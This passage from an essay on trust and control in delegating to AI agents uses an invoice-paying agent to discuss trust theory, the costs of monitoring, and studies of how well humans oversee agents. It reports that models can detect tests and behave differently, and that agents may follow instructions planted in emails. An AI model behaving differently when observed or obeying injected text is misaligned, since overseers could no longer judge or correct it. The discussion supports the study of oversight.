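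A recent experiment illustrates the exchange. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to test whether language models can analyse trust between two people. The researchers wrote a series of conversations between a professor and Alex, who hopes to do a PhD with him. In the fourth, Alex has missed a second deadline and has not asked for help. The professor gives him a simpler task and asks for weekly updates.

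In the analysis by GPT-4o, one of the models, the professor had come to doubt Alex's competence, but both were still willing to make the arrangement work. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the professor's strict trust in Alex has fallen, and he has added feedback (the updates) and an intervention (the simpler task). He still has enough broad trust to keep Alex on.

Control can coexist with some trust, and even with strict trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone's statement about strict trust, that where there is control there is no trust and vice versa, is therefore too strong if taken literally. The professor still has some trust in Alex, or he would not have given him any task. The invoice director may be 95% sure of the agent and check the payments because of the other 5%. If she is completely sure of it but the auditors demand a log, she has both control and strict trust.

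A weaker version of the claim is consistent with these cases. The lower someone's strict trust, the more control she needs before she will delegate. If she herself chooses to add control, this is therefore a sign that her strict trust was lower than the task required, but not that she had none.

### The invoice agent in numbers

Castelfranchi and Falcone give a formula for the degree of trust that a trustor has in a trustee for a task:

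degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness to act

Each term measures how strongly the trustor believes that the corresponding condition holds. "Opportunity" means that circumstances allow the trustee to succeed. For a trustee with a mind, the willingness term is the strength of the trustor's belief that the trustee intends to act, multiplied by the strength of the trustor's belief that the trustee will persist. Castelfranchi and Falcone acknowledge that multiplying the terms assumes they are independent.

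This example uses invented figures and simplifies the strength of each belief to a probability. The director puts the agent's competence at 0.97, its willingness at 0.98, and the chance that outside conditions hold at 0.99. She will delegate only if she expects at least 97% of the bills to come out right.

She then considers adding control. The clerk could check every payment before the bank sends it. She expects him to catch 80% of the agent's failures and repair 90% of those in time, so he would fix 72% of all failures. Alternatively, she could make the agent follow its instructions more reliably, which would raise its willingness to 0.99.

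| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict trust in the agent | 0.97 × 0.98 | 0.951 |
| Adding outside conditions | 0.951 × 0.99 | 0.941 |
| Adding the clerk's checks | (0.951 + 0.049 × 0.72) × 0.99 | 0.976 |
| Raising willingness instead | 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.951 |

Without any control, the director expects 94.1% of the bills to come out right, so she doesn't delegate. The clerk's checks raise that to 97.6%, which is enough for her to delegate. Her strict trust in the agent is 0.951 in both cases, so the increase comes from the checks and not from a better opinion of the agent. If the company receives 2,000 bills a month, the checks reduce the expected number of failures from about 118 to about 47.

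Raising the agent's willingness increases her strict trust from 0.951 to 0.960. With outside conditions included, she expects 95.1% of the bills to come out right, which is still not enough. Raising willingness alone could never be enough, because even an agent that always did what it was able to do would be unable to handle some of the bills and would reach only 96.0%.

The assumption of independence matters most for the clerk. A forged bill good enough to fool the agent may well fool him too. If he catches only 40% of the agent's failures for this reason, expected success falls to 95.9%, and the director should not delegate after all. He has to catch about two thirds of them for expected success to reach her threshold.

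Besides a threshold for the probability of success, Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on the damage a person will accept, however unlikely that damage is and however much she stands to gain. The director might therefore let the agent pay thousands of small bills at a 97.6% probability of success and still refuse to let it pay for a new factory.

### Changing the trustee and repairing the result

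Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two kinds of control, and the example includes both. "Pushing or influencing control" aims to prevent violations and mistakes by making the trustee behave differently, as when the agent's willingness is raised. "Safety, correction, or adjustment control" aims to prevent damage after the trustee has violated the agreement or made a mistake, as the clerk's checking does.

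Management researchers often mean influencing control. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) describe control as directing and regulating behaviour through rules, norms, procedures, incentives and enforcement. Most of these influence what people do before anything goes wrong. Engineers usually mean something closer to adjustment control. When the two groups disagree about whether control affects trust, they may be talking about different kinds of control.

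A single measure can provide both influencing control and adjustment control. If the human clerk knows that the director reads the log every evening, he may take more care, and she can also correct his mistakes. If he doesn't know, or if knowing makes no difference to him, the log only helps her correct mistakes. The director likewise has only adjustment control over an AI agent that has no information about the log, or whose behaviour doesn't change when it has.

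Adjustment control works only if somebody can undo the mistake or stop it from taking effect. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make reversibility one of the features that should decide how people delegate to AI agents. An email, for example, can be changed while it is a draft but not once it is sent. Their examples of irreversible tasks include financial trades, and they recommend stricter limits on authority for such tasks. This is why the clerk in the example checks payments before the bank sends them.

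### The trust that control itself requires

In the example, the director's decision depends as much on the clerk's figures as on the agent's. She has to believe that he will catch most of the failures and correct them in time. These are beliefs about his competence and willingness, so she has strict trust in him. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that control requires new forms of trust and identify several places where this trust is needed.

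The trustor needs to trust the control, or whoever carries it out. She may also need to trust an authority. If the company relies on a contract with the firm that sold the agent, the contract is useful only if a court would enforce it and the firm expects it to. And she has to trust the trustee not to evade the checks. A dishonest clerk who knows that the director reads the log could keep his own payments out of it.

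This last form of trust now seems relevant to software, though it might not have until recently. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that, in controlled settings, leading language models can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. A director who tested such an agent for a month might learn mainly how it behaves during tests.

The director can have someone check the clerk, and someone else check that person, and stop as soon as she reaches someone she trusts enough for the job. Control can therefore require trust in the controller without leading to an endless regress, because she does not have to remove all need for trust.

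Checking a payment is also easier than making it. The agent may have to make sense of a badly scanned bill in a foreign language to pay an invoice correctly, while the clerk who checks the payment may only have to compare two numbers. Control is worth having when the director has better grounds for trusting the check than for trusting the agent. If the check is another AI agent of the same make, which is just as easily misled by urgent emails, she may gain very little.

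The point also applies to "trustless" arrangements. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, allow "trustless" delegation, whereas open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. If a program checks every step of a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so the reader needs no strict trust in the author. But the reader still counts on the checking program, and on whoever translated the original problem into a form the program could check, so it is misleading to call the whole arrangement "trustless".

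### Can control change strict trust?

Adjustment control did not change the director's strict trust in the agent. But Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that control can increase or reduce strict trust. It can increase it by making the trustee more willing or more effective. Regular checks might help a careless clerk concentrate, which would give the director reason to think better of his work. The same checks might offend a careful clerk, who decides that he need not make an effort if nobody trusts him. Or he might grow lazy because he knows that someone will correct his mistakes. *Trust Theory* has a section headed "Control Kills Trust", and experiments are needed to find out how often control reduces trust.

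The claim that influencing control raises strict trust has a difficulty. Castelfranchi and Falcone say control is needed because trust in the trustee's "autonomous willingness and competence" would not be enough. Suppose a clerk works carefully only because the director reads the log. He is more willing to do the job properly than he was before she started reading it, but his willingness is hardly autonomous, and it would disappear if she stopped.

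The director would therefore be wrong to treat the clerk's improvement like any other rise in strict trust. She might conclude that he has become reliable, stop checking him and find that he hasn't. One way to save the claim is to distinguish lasting changes in the trustee from changes that last only as long as the control does. If a new clerk learns from the corrections and would now do the job well unobserved, he has earned more strict trust. If he does better only while he is being checked, the director can expect better results but should attribute them partly to the log.

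### Is broad trust still trust?

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust ends with the words "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Lumineau and colleagues, like many writers, omit this clause when they quote the definition. The full definition may look like a rival to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory because it seems to separate trust from control.

But "irrespective of" means "regardless of", not "without". Someone who runs irrespective of the weather also runs when it is sunny. On this reading, the clause allows a person to trust someone whom she can monitor, provided that she would still be willing to be vulnerable without the monitoring or control.

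The director in the example fails this test. She would not have handed over the invoices at 94.1%, so she does not trust the agent with them in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense, although she delegates to it. Another director would be satisfied with 93% and checks the payments only because the auditors insist, so this director passes. Both have the same strict trust in the agent and the same controls. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition is therefore compatible with the idea of strict trust, but it also requires that strict trust, together with outside conditions, would have been enough for the person to delegate. It doesn't support calling the first director's attitude trust in the agent.

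Broad trust overlaps with what Luhmann called confidence. It includes the director's beliefs about the bank, the courts and the power supply, which look like the things that Luhmann's Sunday walkers take for granted. But broad trust is not just a new name for confidence, because the two distinctions divide cases differently. Luhmann asks whether a person considered an alternative, and therefore whether she could come to regret her choice. He says explicitly that the difference is not one of probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone ask whether success depends on the trustee or on something else.

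These questions can have different answers. Suppose the director compared three banks and chose hers because it offered a cap on automatic payments. If the cap fails, she may regret her choice, so in Luhmann's terms she trusted the bank. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, the cap is a control on the agent and not part of her strict trust in it. If it never occurred to her that the old clerk might steal, Luhmann would say that she had confidence in him, but Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that she had strict trust. One person can easily have both of Luhmann's attitudes. In his example, people have confidence in money because they use it every day without deciding whether to accept it, but they need trust to invest it in one company rather than another.

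Luhmann also warns against treating confidence and trust as a fixed total, where more of one means less of the other. Legal protection, for example, can make people feel secure enough to trust more easily in other relationships. Control can have a similar effect. Once the cap is in place, the director may let the agent deal with suppliers she has never heard of, and so rely on it for more than she did before she had any control over it. The arithmetic of the invoice example leaves this out because it keeps the task the same while the safeguards change.

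Castelfranchi and Falcone count reliance on a contract or a monitor as trust because it involves beliefs of the same kind as relying on a person. A company that signs a contract believes that the other side will keep to it, or that a court is able and willing to enforce it. In the second case, the company trusts the court, and its trust again consists of beliefs about competence and willingness. Many people would object that a company signs a contract because it does not trust the other side, and that "trust" in the contract is only a manner of speaking. In the introduction to *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone list this among the restrictions on the word that they refuse to impose: "There is no trust when there are contracts, laws, authorities involved."

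The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that control can remove the need to count on anybody. It works less well against a philosopher such as Baier, for whom trust involves good will. Baier could agree that the director has beliefs about the cap, and that these beliefs play the same role in the director's decision as beliefs about a person would. But she could still say that the director merely relies on the cap, because a line of code bears no one good or ill will. On this view, the director trusts the bank's staff, who could switch the cap off.

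## Does adding control weaken trust or strengthen it?

The clerk's checks didn't change the AI agent, but people react to being checked. A person may become less willing to do a good job, and then he deserves less trust. The director may also never find out what he would do without the checks, which gives her less reason to trust him later. Researchers call both effects damage to trust from control, although the first changes the trustee and the second limits what the trustor knows about him.

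### Control and willingness

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured how control affects willingness in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Participants played a game in pairs that can be pictured as an employer and a worker. The worker starts with 120 points and the employer with none. The worker decides how many points to give up, and the employer receives two points for each. Before the worker decides, the employer chooses whether to require a minimum.

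Most workers did not act as if they cared only about their own points. A worker who did would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one were imposed, so the employer would do best always to impose one. When the available minimum was 10 points, workers gave an average of 23.0 points if the employer left them free but only 17.5 if she imposed it, which reduced her income from 46 points to 35. With a minimum of 5, the average fell from 25.1 to 12.2. A minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the lost goodwill.

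Most of the workers who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Another version of the game supports this explanation. Workers gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when an employer chose it. The limit was the same, but workers could no longer infer the employer's opinion of them from it.

A minimum raises the average by forcing selfish workers to give more, but lowers it by leading some generous workers to give less. Suppose six out of ten workers would freely give 40 points and the other four would give nothing, for an average of 24. A minimum of 10 makes the four selfish workers give 10 each. If the six generous workers cut their gifts to 20, the average falls to 16. If they cut them only to 35, the average rises to 25. The generous workers' smaller gifts are a hidden cost of control in both cases, but the employer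 ends up worse off only in the first.

*Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, repeated the versions of the experiment with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly reduce the benefit of the minimum. So there is good evidence that control makes some people less generous, but much weaker evidence that employers would usually do better without it.

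Control may also change how people see themselves. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, describes a process in which people who behave well under enforcement credit the enforcement for their behaviour and come to see themselves as less trustworthy than they are. Similarly, students can lose interest in a subject they enjoy once someone pays them for good grades. If a director checks a careful clerk's payments every evening, the clerk might eventually conclude that he is careful because of the checks. If the director then stopped checking, the clerk might become less careful than he was before the checks began.

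### What a trustor can learn under control

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied the trustor's side in an experiment published in 2002. As Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes it, the first player in each pair received $8. She could keep the money, which left the second player with nothing, or hand it over, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the $24 equally or keep $20 and return only $4. The first player could therefore expect to earn more by handing the money over if she thought an equal split was more likely than not.

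The pairs played four rounds. Some first players learned that the second player had chosen a binding contract, then learned after two rounds that he had rejected it. While the contract was in force, all of them handed over the money. After he rejected it, only about 40% did. Among first players who never had a contract, about 86% handed over the money at the start, and this share did not drop in the third round.

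In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the contract gave every first player enough broad trust to hand over the money, but no reason to increase her strict trust. Two rounds of equal splits under the contract don't show whether a second player is honest, because he has to split the money. Without a contract, each equal split is evidence about his honesty, because he could have kept the $20.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A player who rejects a contract that he previously accepted may be planning to cheat, so some first players may have become suspicious for a good reason unrelated to what they had failed to learn. But Kuwabara also cites several other studies in which people whose enforcement had ended trusted or cooperated less than people who had never had any.

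*Risk and trust in social exchange* describes a related experiment that did not depend on anyone rejecting a contract. It compared people who negotiated binding agreements with people who did things for each other and hoped to get something back. The second group came to trust their partners more and felt more committed to them. The explanation, which goes back to earlier theorists of social exchange, is that people can show they are trustworthy only when there is a risk that they won't be.

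The sociologist Coye Cheshire applies this idea to the internet. His *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?* (2011) distinguishes trust between people from assurance, meaning arrangements that limit the risk and ambiguity of dealing with others. Ethnography Matters' *A sociologist’s guide to trust and design* (2012) reports an experiment in which Cheshire and his colleagues found that the potential for trust between people grew with uncertainty. A guarantee like eBay's might therefore make buyers safer but give them less opportunity to learn to trust sellers.

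A buyer who only wants a camera may not mind the lack of trust. If the guarantee refunds her whenever the camera fails to arrive, she doesn't need an opinion of the seller. The lack of trust becomes a problem if she later has to deal with him without the guarantee, or wants something it doesn't cover. Uncertainty gives the seller a chance to cheat as well as to prove himself, so it doesn't help her if he turns out to be dishonest.

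People may learn most about each other when they face some risk but not too much. Kuwabara argues that strangers online avoid each other if there is no enforcement, and learn nothing about each other if a contract removes the risk. Reviews and ratings reduce the risk without removing it, because a seller with a good record can still cheat. In his experiments simulating an online market, reputation systems made people more trusting and trustworthy towards strangers, whereas contracts and repeated dealings with the same partner did not. This shows that some forms of control can increase trust in people generally, but not that a buyer learns more about a particular seller from ratings.

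Ethnography Matters describes a game that Cheshire and his colleagues ran in the United States and Japan. In both countries, cooperation improved when players could limit their risk by choosing how much to entrust to a partner. The director can do something similar with a new clerk by letting him pay bills of up to 50 euros on his own, then 500, then 5,000. The limit is a form of control, but it still lets him make mistakes that she can afford.

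### Contracts between companies

Management researchers have argued for decades about whether contracts and trust are substitutes or complements. On the substitute view, a contract lets two companies work together by protecting them from each other's opportunism, even if it keeps them from developing trust. On the complement view, a contract makes clear what each company must do, and the companies learn about each other as they carry it out.

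Studies support both views. *The Hidden Cost of Contracts on Relationships and Performance* reports field and laboratory studies in which having a contract led people to expect more conflict, and they then cooperated less. Teams whose contracts included sanctions also performed poorly. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, however, concluded that formal contracts and cooperative relationships support each other. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents their study as a challenge to social scientists' usual assumptions.

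Poppo and Zenger's conclusion is difficult to prove with data from existing relationships. Companies that already trust each other may take on larger projects together, which need longer contracts. Trust and detailed contracts would then appear together even if the contracts did not increase trust. The experiments avoid this problem, but they leave out much of what happens between companies. Splitting $24 takes no skill, so the second player in Malhotra and Murnighan's game could only show whether he was honest.

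Business partners also have to find out whether the other is competent. In another of Cheshire's experiments, participants could invest $5 in the online seller they found most trustworthy. Competence mattered more to them when they were buying a used camera, and motivation mattered more when they were hiring someone to design a website. A contract can force a web designer to deliver a site by Friday, but it can't make her good at her job, so her client will still learn a lot about her competence, even if he learns little about her goodwill. This could explain part of the disagreement over whether control weakens or strengthens trust.

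Das and Teng, in *Trust, Control, and Risk in Strategic Alliances*, use a similar distinction. They treat trust and control as the two main influences on how risky an alliance between companies is. Trust in a partner's goodwill makes the risk that it won't cooperate seem smaller. Trust in its competence matters for another risk, that the alliance will fail even though both partners do their best. They expect strict rules and targets to undermine trust, but they think that control through shared goals and values can build it. Their article proposes a framework but doesn't test it, and a sceptic might ask whether shared values are a form of control.

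Imbert's *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* reviews how more recent research has moved from asking whether having a contract affects trust to asking how the contract's contents do. A clause that fines the supplier for every hour a delivery is late might cause offense, but one that says whom to call about the delay probably wouldn't. Imbert also says that much remains uncertain about how contracts affect trust.

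Möllering calls trust and control a duality, rather than substitutes or complements. In his view, each presupposes the other and helps to create it, but neither can be reduced to the other. For example, a publisher can expect a politician to deliver a manuscript because he means well, which is trust, or because a contract and his public reputation constrain him, which is control. In practice she can hardly separate the two, because her opinion of him affects how she reads the contract, and his willingness to sign it affects her opinion of him. The duality view describes real negotiations well, but it doesn't predict whether adding another clause would make her trust him more or less.

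Lumineau and colleagues focus on how control and trust affect each other over time, which helps to reconcile the two camps. Control reduces the trust the director needs when she hands over a task, but a year later it may have increased or reduced the trust she has. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same contract if one asks how much trust it requires and the other asks how much it produces.

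### Users who can adjust an algorithm

Software can't be offended, so controlling it might strengthen trust without the hidden drawbacks of controlling people. The best-known evidence, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, predates today's AI agents. It followed earlier work showing that people often abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

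Participants predicted how well school students had done on a standardised maths test, and could earn more money by predicting accurately. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was imperfect. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, about a third chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentile points, about three quarters did. In a second experiment, allowing adjustments of up to 2 points raised the share from just under half to about 70%.

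Choosing the model shows only that participants relied on it. But those who could adjust the model were also more likely to believe it was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again for later predictions. Control seems to have improved their opinion of the model as well as their willingness to use it.

The participants may not have had good reason for their better opinion. An adjustment of 2 points can barely improve a prediction that is wrong by 20. If they had calculated how much safer the adjustment made them, as the director did with the clerk's checks, it should hardly have affected their choice. They apparently valued having some say in the result. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust that grows for this reason is unwarranted, because making the model worse would not necessarily reduce that trust.

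In this experiment, the unwarranted trust did no harm, because the model was usually better than the participants and using it improved their predictions. It could do harm with a worse model. Suppose the invoice agent asks the director to approve each payment, and she clicks "approve" 2,000 times a month without reading. She may feel in charge and trust the agent more, even though her approvals protect the company from almost nothing. Reading 50 of the payments properly would give her better grounds for trust.

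### AI systems that react to tests

Castelfranchi and Falcone knew that surveillance can change people, but they expected artificial agents to be too simple to be changed by it. This was reasonable for the software of the time. A program that pays every bill with a valid order number will pay the same bills whether or not anyone reads its log, because its rules don't depend on the log.

An agent built on a large language model is different because any text it receives can affect its behavior, including text that suggests it is being tested. Leading AI laboratories have recently reported the sensitivity to tests that Tomašev and colleagues mention, so we can no longer rely on Castelfranchi and Falcone's expectation for the most capable systems. This sensitivity need not involve resentment or loss of motivation, so it doesn't show that control reduces AI systems' effort as it reduced the effort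 of Falk and Kosfeld's workers. But it makes it harder for the director to know how the agent behaves when it isn't being tested, much as binding contracts made it harder for Malhotra and Murnighan's players to judge whether their partners were trustworthy.

Suppose the agent pays 99% of bills correctly when something suggests a test and 95% otherwise. In a trial month with 2,000 bills, the director would see about 20 mistakes and expect the same afterwards. In a normal month with as many bills, the agent would make about 100. Extending the trial to a year would make her estimate of the 99% rate more precise but give her no information about the 95% rate.

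The important question here is whether the agent has any sign of being observed, not whether anyone is observing it. If the agent has no information about a log, the log is good evidence of how the agent behaves when it has no sign of a test, and the agent won't become careless if the director stops reading the log. A trial with play money and suppliers called "Test Company 1" is much less informative, even if the director studies every payment.

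An obvious sign of observation can still be useful. If the agent makes fewer mistakes when it is told that an auditor will review every payment, the company may want to keep that statement in the instructions. The statement would act as influencing control, although a new version of the agent might respond to it differently.

She can also make her tests harder to tell from ordinary work, for example by slipping a few forged bills of her own in among the real ones, with the bank ready to block the payments. If the agent catches as many of them as it caught in the trial month, she has a reason to trust it that the trial alone couldn't give her. If it catches fewer, she has learned that the trial overstated its ability, without having paid a forged bill to find out.

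## Does a controllable AI system still have to be trusted?

A director who cannot tell how the agent behaves outside tests might decide she doesn't need to know. If she can stop every wrong payment before the bank sends it, she has little reason to care how often the agent makes one. Whether she can stop them all depends on both the software and the people who watch it.

### What the software has to allow

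Under the ISO/IEC specification, a controllable agent shows its state to a controller and carries out the controller's instructions. ISO/IEC describe a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. For the invoice agent, the control system might consist of the queue of pending payments, the cancel button and the software that connects them to the bank.

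The specification's other main terms can also be applied to the agent:

| Term | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control | The cancel button next to a pending payment |
| Transfer of control | A change of controller, in which one releases the control points and another takes them over | The clerk goes home and a colleague takes over the queue |
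| Cost of control | The resources that control uses up and its effects on the surroundings | The clerk's hours, and suppliers who wait longer for their money |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | All payments are on hold and none is urgent |
| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions | The agent keeps paying after the cancel button has lost its connection |

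Stopping the agent doesn't always put it in a safe state. If the electricity bill is due today, holding all payments may cause the company to lose power. ISO/IEC also count uncertain states as unsafe, so the agent is in an unsafe state if nobody can tell whether it has paid a bill, even if it has paid correctly. A transfer of control can create uncertainty too. The clerk may leave at five thinking his colleague is watching the queue, while she thinks he is staying until six.

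ISO/IEC suggest controllability as a substitute for explainability when nobody can fully explain an AI system. They don't suggest it as a substitute for trust, which they say controllability helps to establish.

### The case for control instead of trust

A bolder argument would be that a controllable system doesn't have to be trusted at all. A driving instructor can let a stranger drive without trusting them to stop at a red light, because the instructor has a brake pedal too.

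The argument can be made exact for the invoice agent. Suppose the agent gets a share *r* of the bills right by itself, and the clerk catches and repairs a share *c* of the rest. Leaving aside failures by the bank, the share of bills that come out right is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

If *c* is 1, the result is 1 whatever *r* is. The agent could be careless, incompetent or influenced by a forger, and the suppliers would still get the right amounts. The director would not need to believe that the agent is competent or willing, the two beliefs that make up strict trust.

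The agent's reliability would still affect the cost. If it got half of the month's 2,000 bills wrong, the clerk would have to correct 1,000 of them, and he might as well pay all the bills himself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work by themselves.

The formula also assumes that the clerk never makes a correct payment wrong. Suppose the agent gets 100 of the 2,000 bills wrong and the clerk corrects 72 of them. If he also wrongly changes 4% of the 1,900 correct payments, he creates 76 new mistakes, and the company would have fewer mistakes without him. People who override an algorithm do not always improve on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time.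 Their error rates in judging who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without the algorithm.

Still, if *c* were close to 1 and the clerk rarely spoiled anything, the argument would be good. The instructor comes close because he can see the red light, has time to brake and watches only one learner.

### Four payments that go wrong

ISO/IEC recommend that each state of a system last long enough for people to test it and act on it. If an agent proposes and sends a payment within a fraction of a second, the payment isn't pending long enough for anyone to check or stop it, and some payments can't be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about an irreversible action only after taking it.

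The bank could hold every payment for a day, but the director would have to trust it to do so. If the delay annoys suppliers, she could have the bank hold only the payments that the agent marks as unusual. She would then be trusting the agent again, and spotting forged bills is difficult because forgers try to make them look ordinary.

Other faults go unnoticed. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, point out that users have to find a problem before they can take control to correct it. They watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and refuse irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final answer was still wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

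Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, when there were only two. Every control worked, but the participant had no reason to use them. A clerk who relies on the agent's own log has to trust that it is accurate, and the director has to trust the agent not to make any kind of mistake that the clerk wouldn't notice.

The clerk may also not have enough time to check every bill. With 2,000 bills a month, he sees about 100 each working day, and five minutes on each would take more than eight hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue," in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The paper adds that people lose skills they no longer practise, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony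 of automation. After a year of approving the agent's payments, the clerk may be worse at spotting a forgery than when he paid the bills himself. The director has to trust him to read the last bill of the day as carefully as the first, or trust whoever decides which bills he can skip.

Finally, the agent may not follow an instruction. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, notes that language models can disregard their instructions and do not seem to distinguish clearly between instructions and other content. If the director types "stop paying this supplier," the agent processes her message as text alongside the supplier's emails, one of which may say the opposite. The agent could then fail ISO/IEC's condition about carrying out instructions when she needs it to comply.

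If the director withdraws the agent's access to the bank account, the payments stop whatever the agent does with her message. Alglave recommends this kind of enforceable limit in the system around the model, instead of controlling the model through prompts alone. The director no longer has to trust the agent to obey her, but she does have to trust the bank to refuse its payments.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

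Recent experiments give some idea of how large *c* is in practice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, test or edit the code, or question the agent.

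Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A director would therefore learn very little from asking such an overseer whether everything was in order.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%. In other tasks, the agent's mistake made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after one of these failures, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning may not keep people alert for long.

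A better display doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people each judge eight finished results from the browser agent, half of which were wrong. Participants judged 73% of the results correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. That difference was too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. But when participants accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

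The lowest figures come from a much larger study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to have to approve its commands one by one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Once in each session, it changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

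An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone. A human overseer may therefore add much less to an automated one than would be expected from their separate catch rates.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Developers might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own files. But in ordinary use they approve 97% of permission requests, so they probably don't examine each one closely.

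Expertise does not reliably protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to believe the later ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

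Other evidence is more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked debt cases for requirements such as the date of the last payment. They got that requirement right 87% of the time with AI advice and 78% without. They relied slightly too much on wrong advice, but the advice helped overall. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests.

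People therefore seem to judge a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. The director could ask the clerk to review each new supplier instead of every bill. The clerk would probably do this more carefully, but he would miss a wrong account number on a bill from an existing supplier.

Most of these studies used artificial tasks, and none involved invoices, so the director can't learn from them how good her clerk is. But they show that she shouldn't assume he is good. If he fixed only 39% of the agent's failures, as the programmers did, he would fall well short of what she needed from him in the earlier example to delegate.

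### Meaningful human control

The clerk who approves a forged bill without reading it has a working cancel button but doesn't control the payment in any useful sense. He lacks what military ethicists call "meaningful human control." The campaign group Article 36 called for such control over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and many governments agreed without settling what the term meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to define it, using a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions.

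In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account", Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what the weapon does, but he may know nothing about the target. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. To test for it, we have to ask what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. The program was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos, so it seemed to work but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an invoice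 agent that pays familiar-looking senders could have a perfect record until a forger copied a familiar name.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. The same person must understand both. Suppose the engineers who built the invoice agent know that urgent emails can mislead it, but assume that customers will check the payments. The director knows that she is responsible for the payments, but thinks that nothing can mislead the agent. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though the agent has a working stop button.

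Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that meaningful human control combines understanding, effective intervention and traceable responsibility, not just a right to operate the system, but acknowledges that the concept still has no universally accepted definition. Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective, especially if the system works at a speed and scale beyond human abilities.

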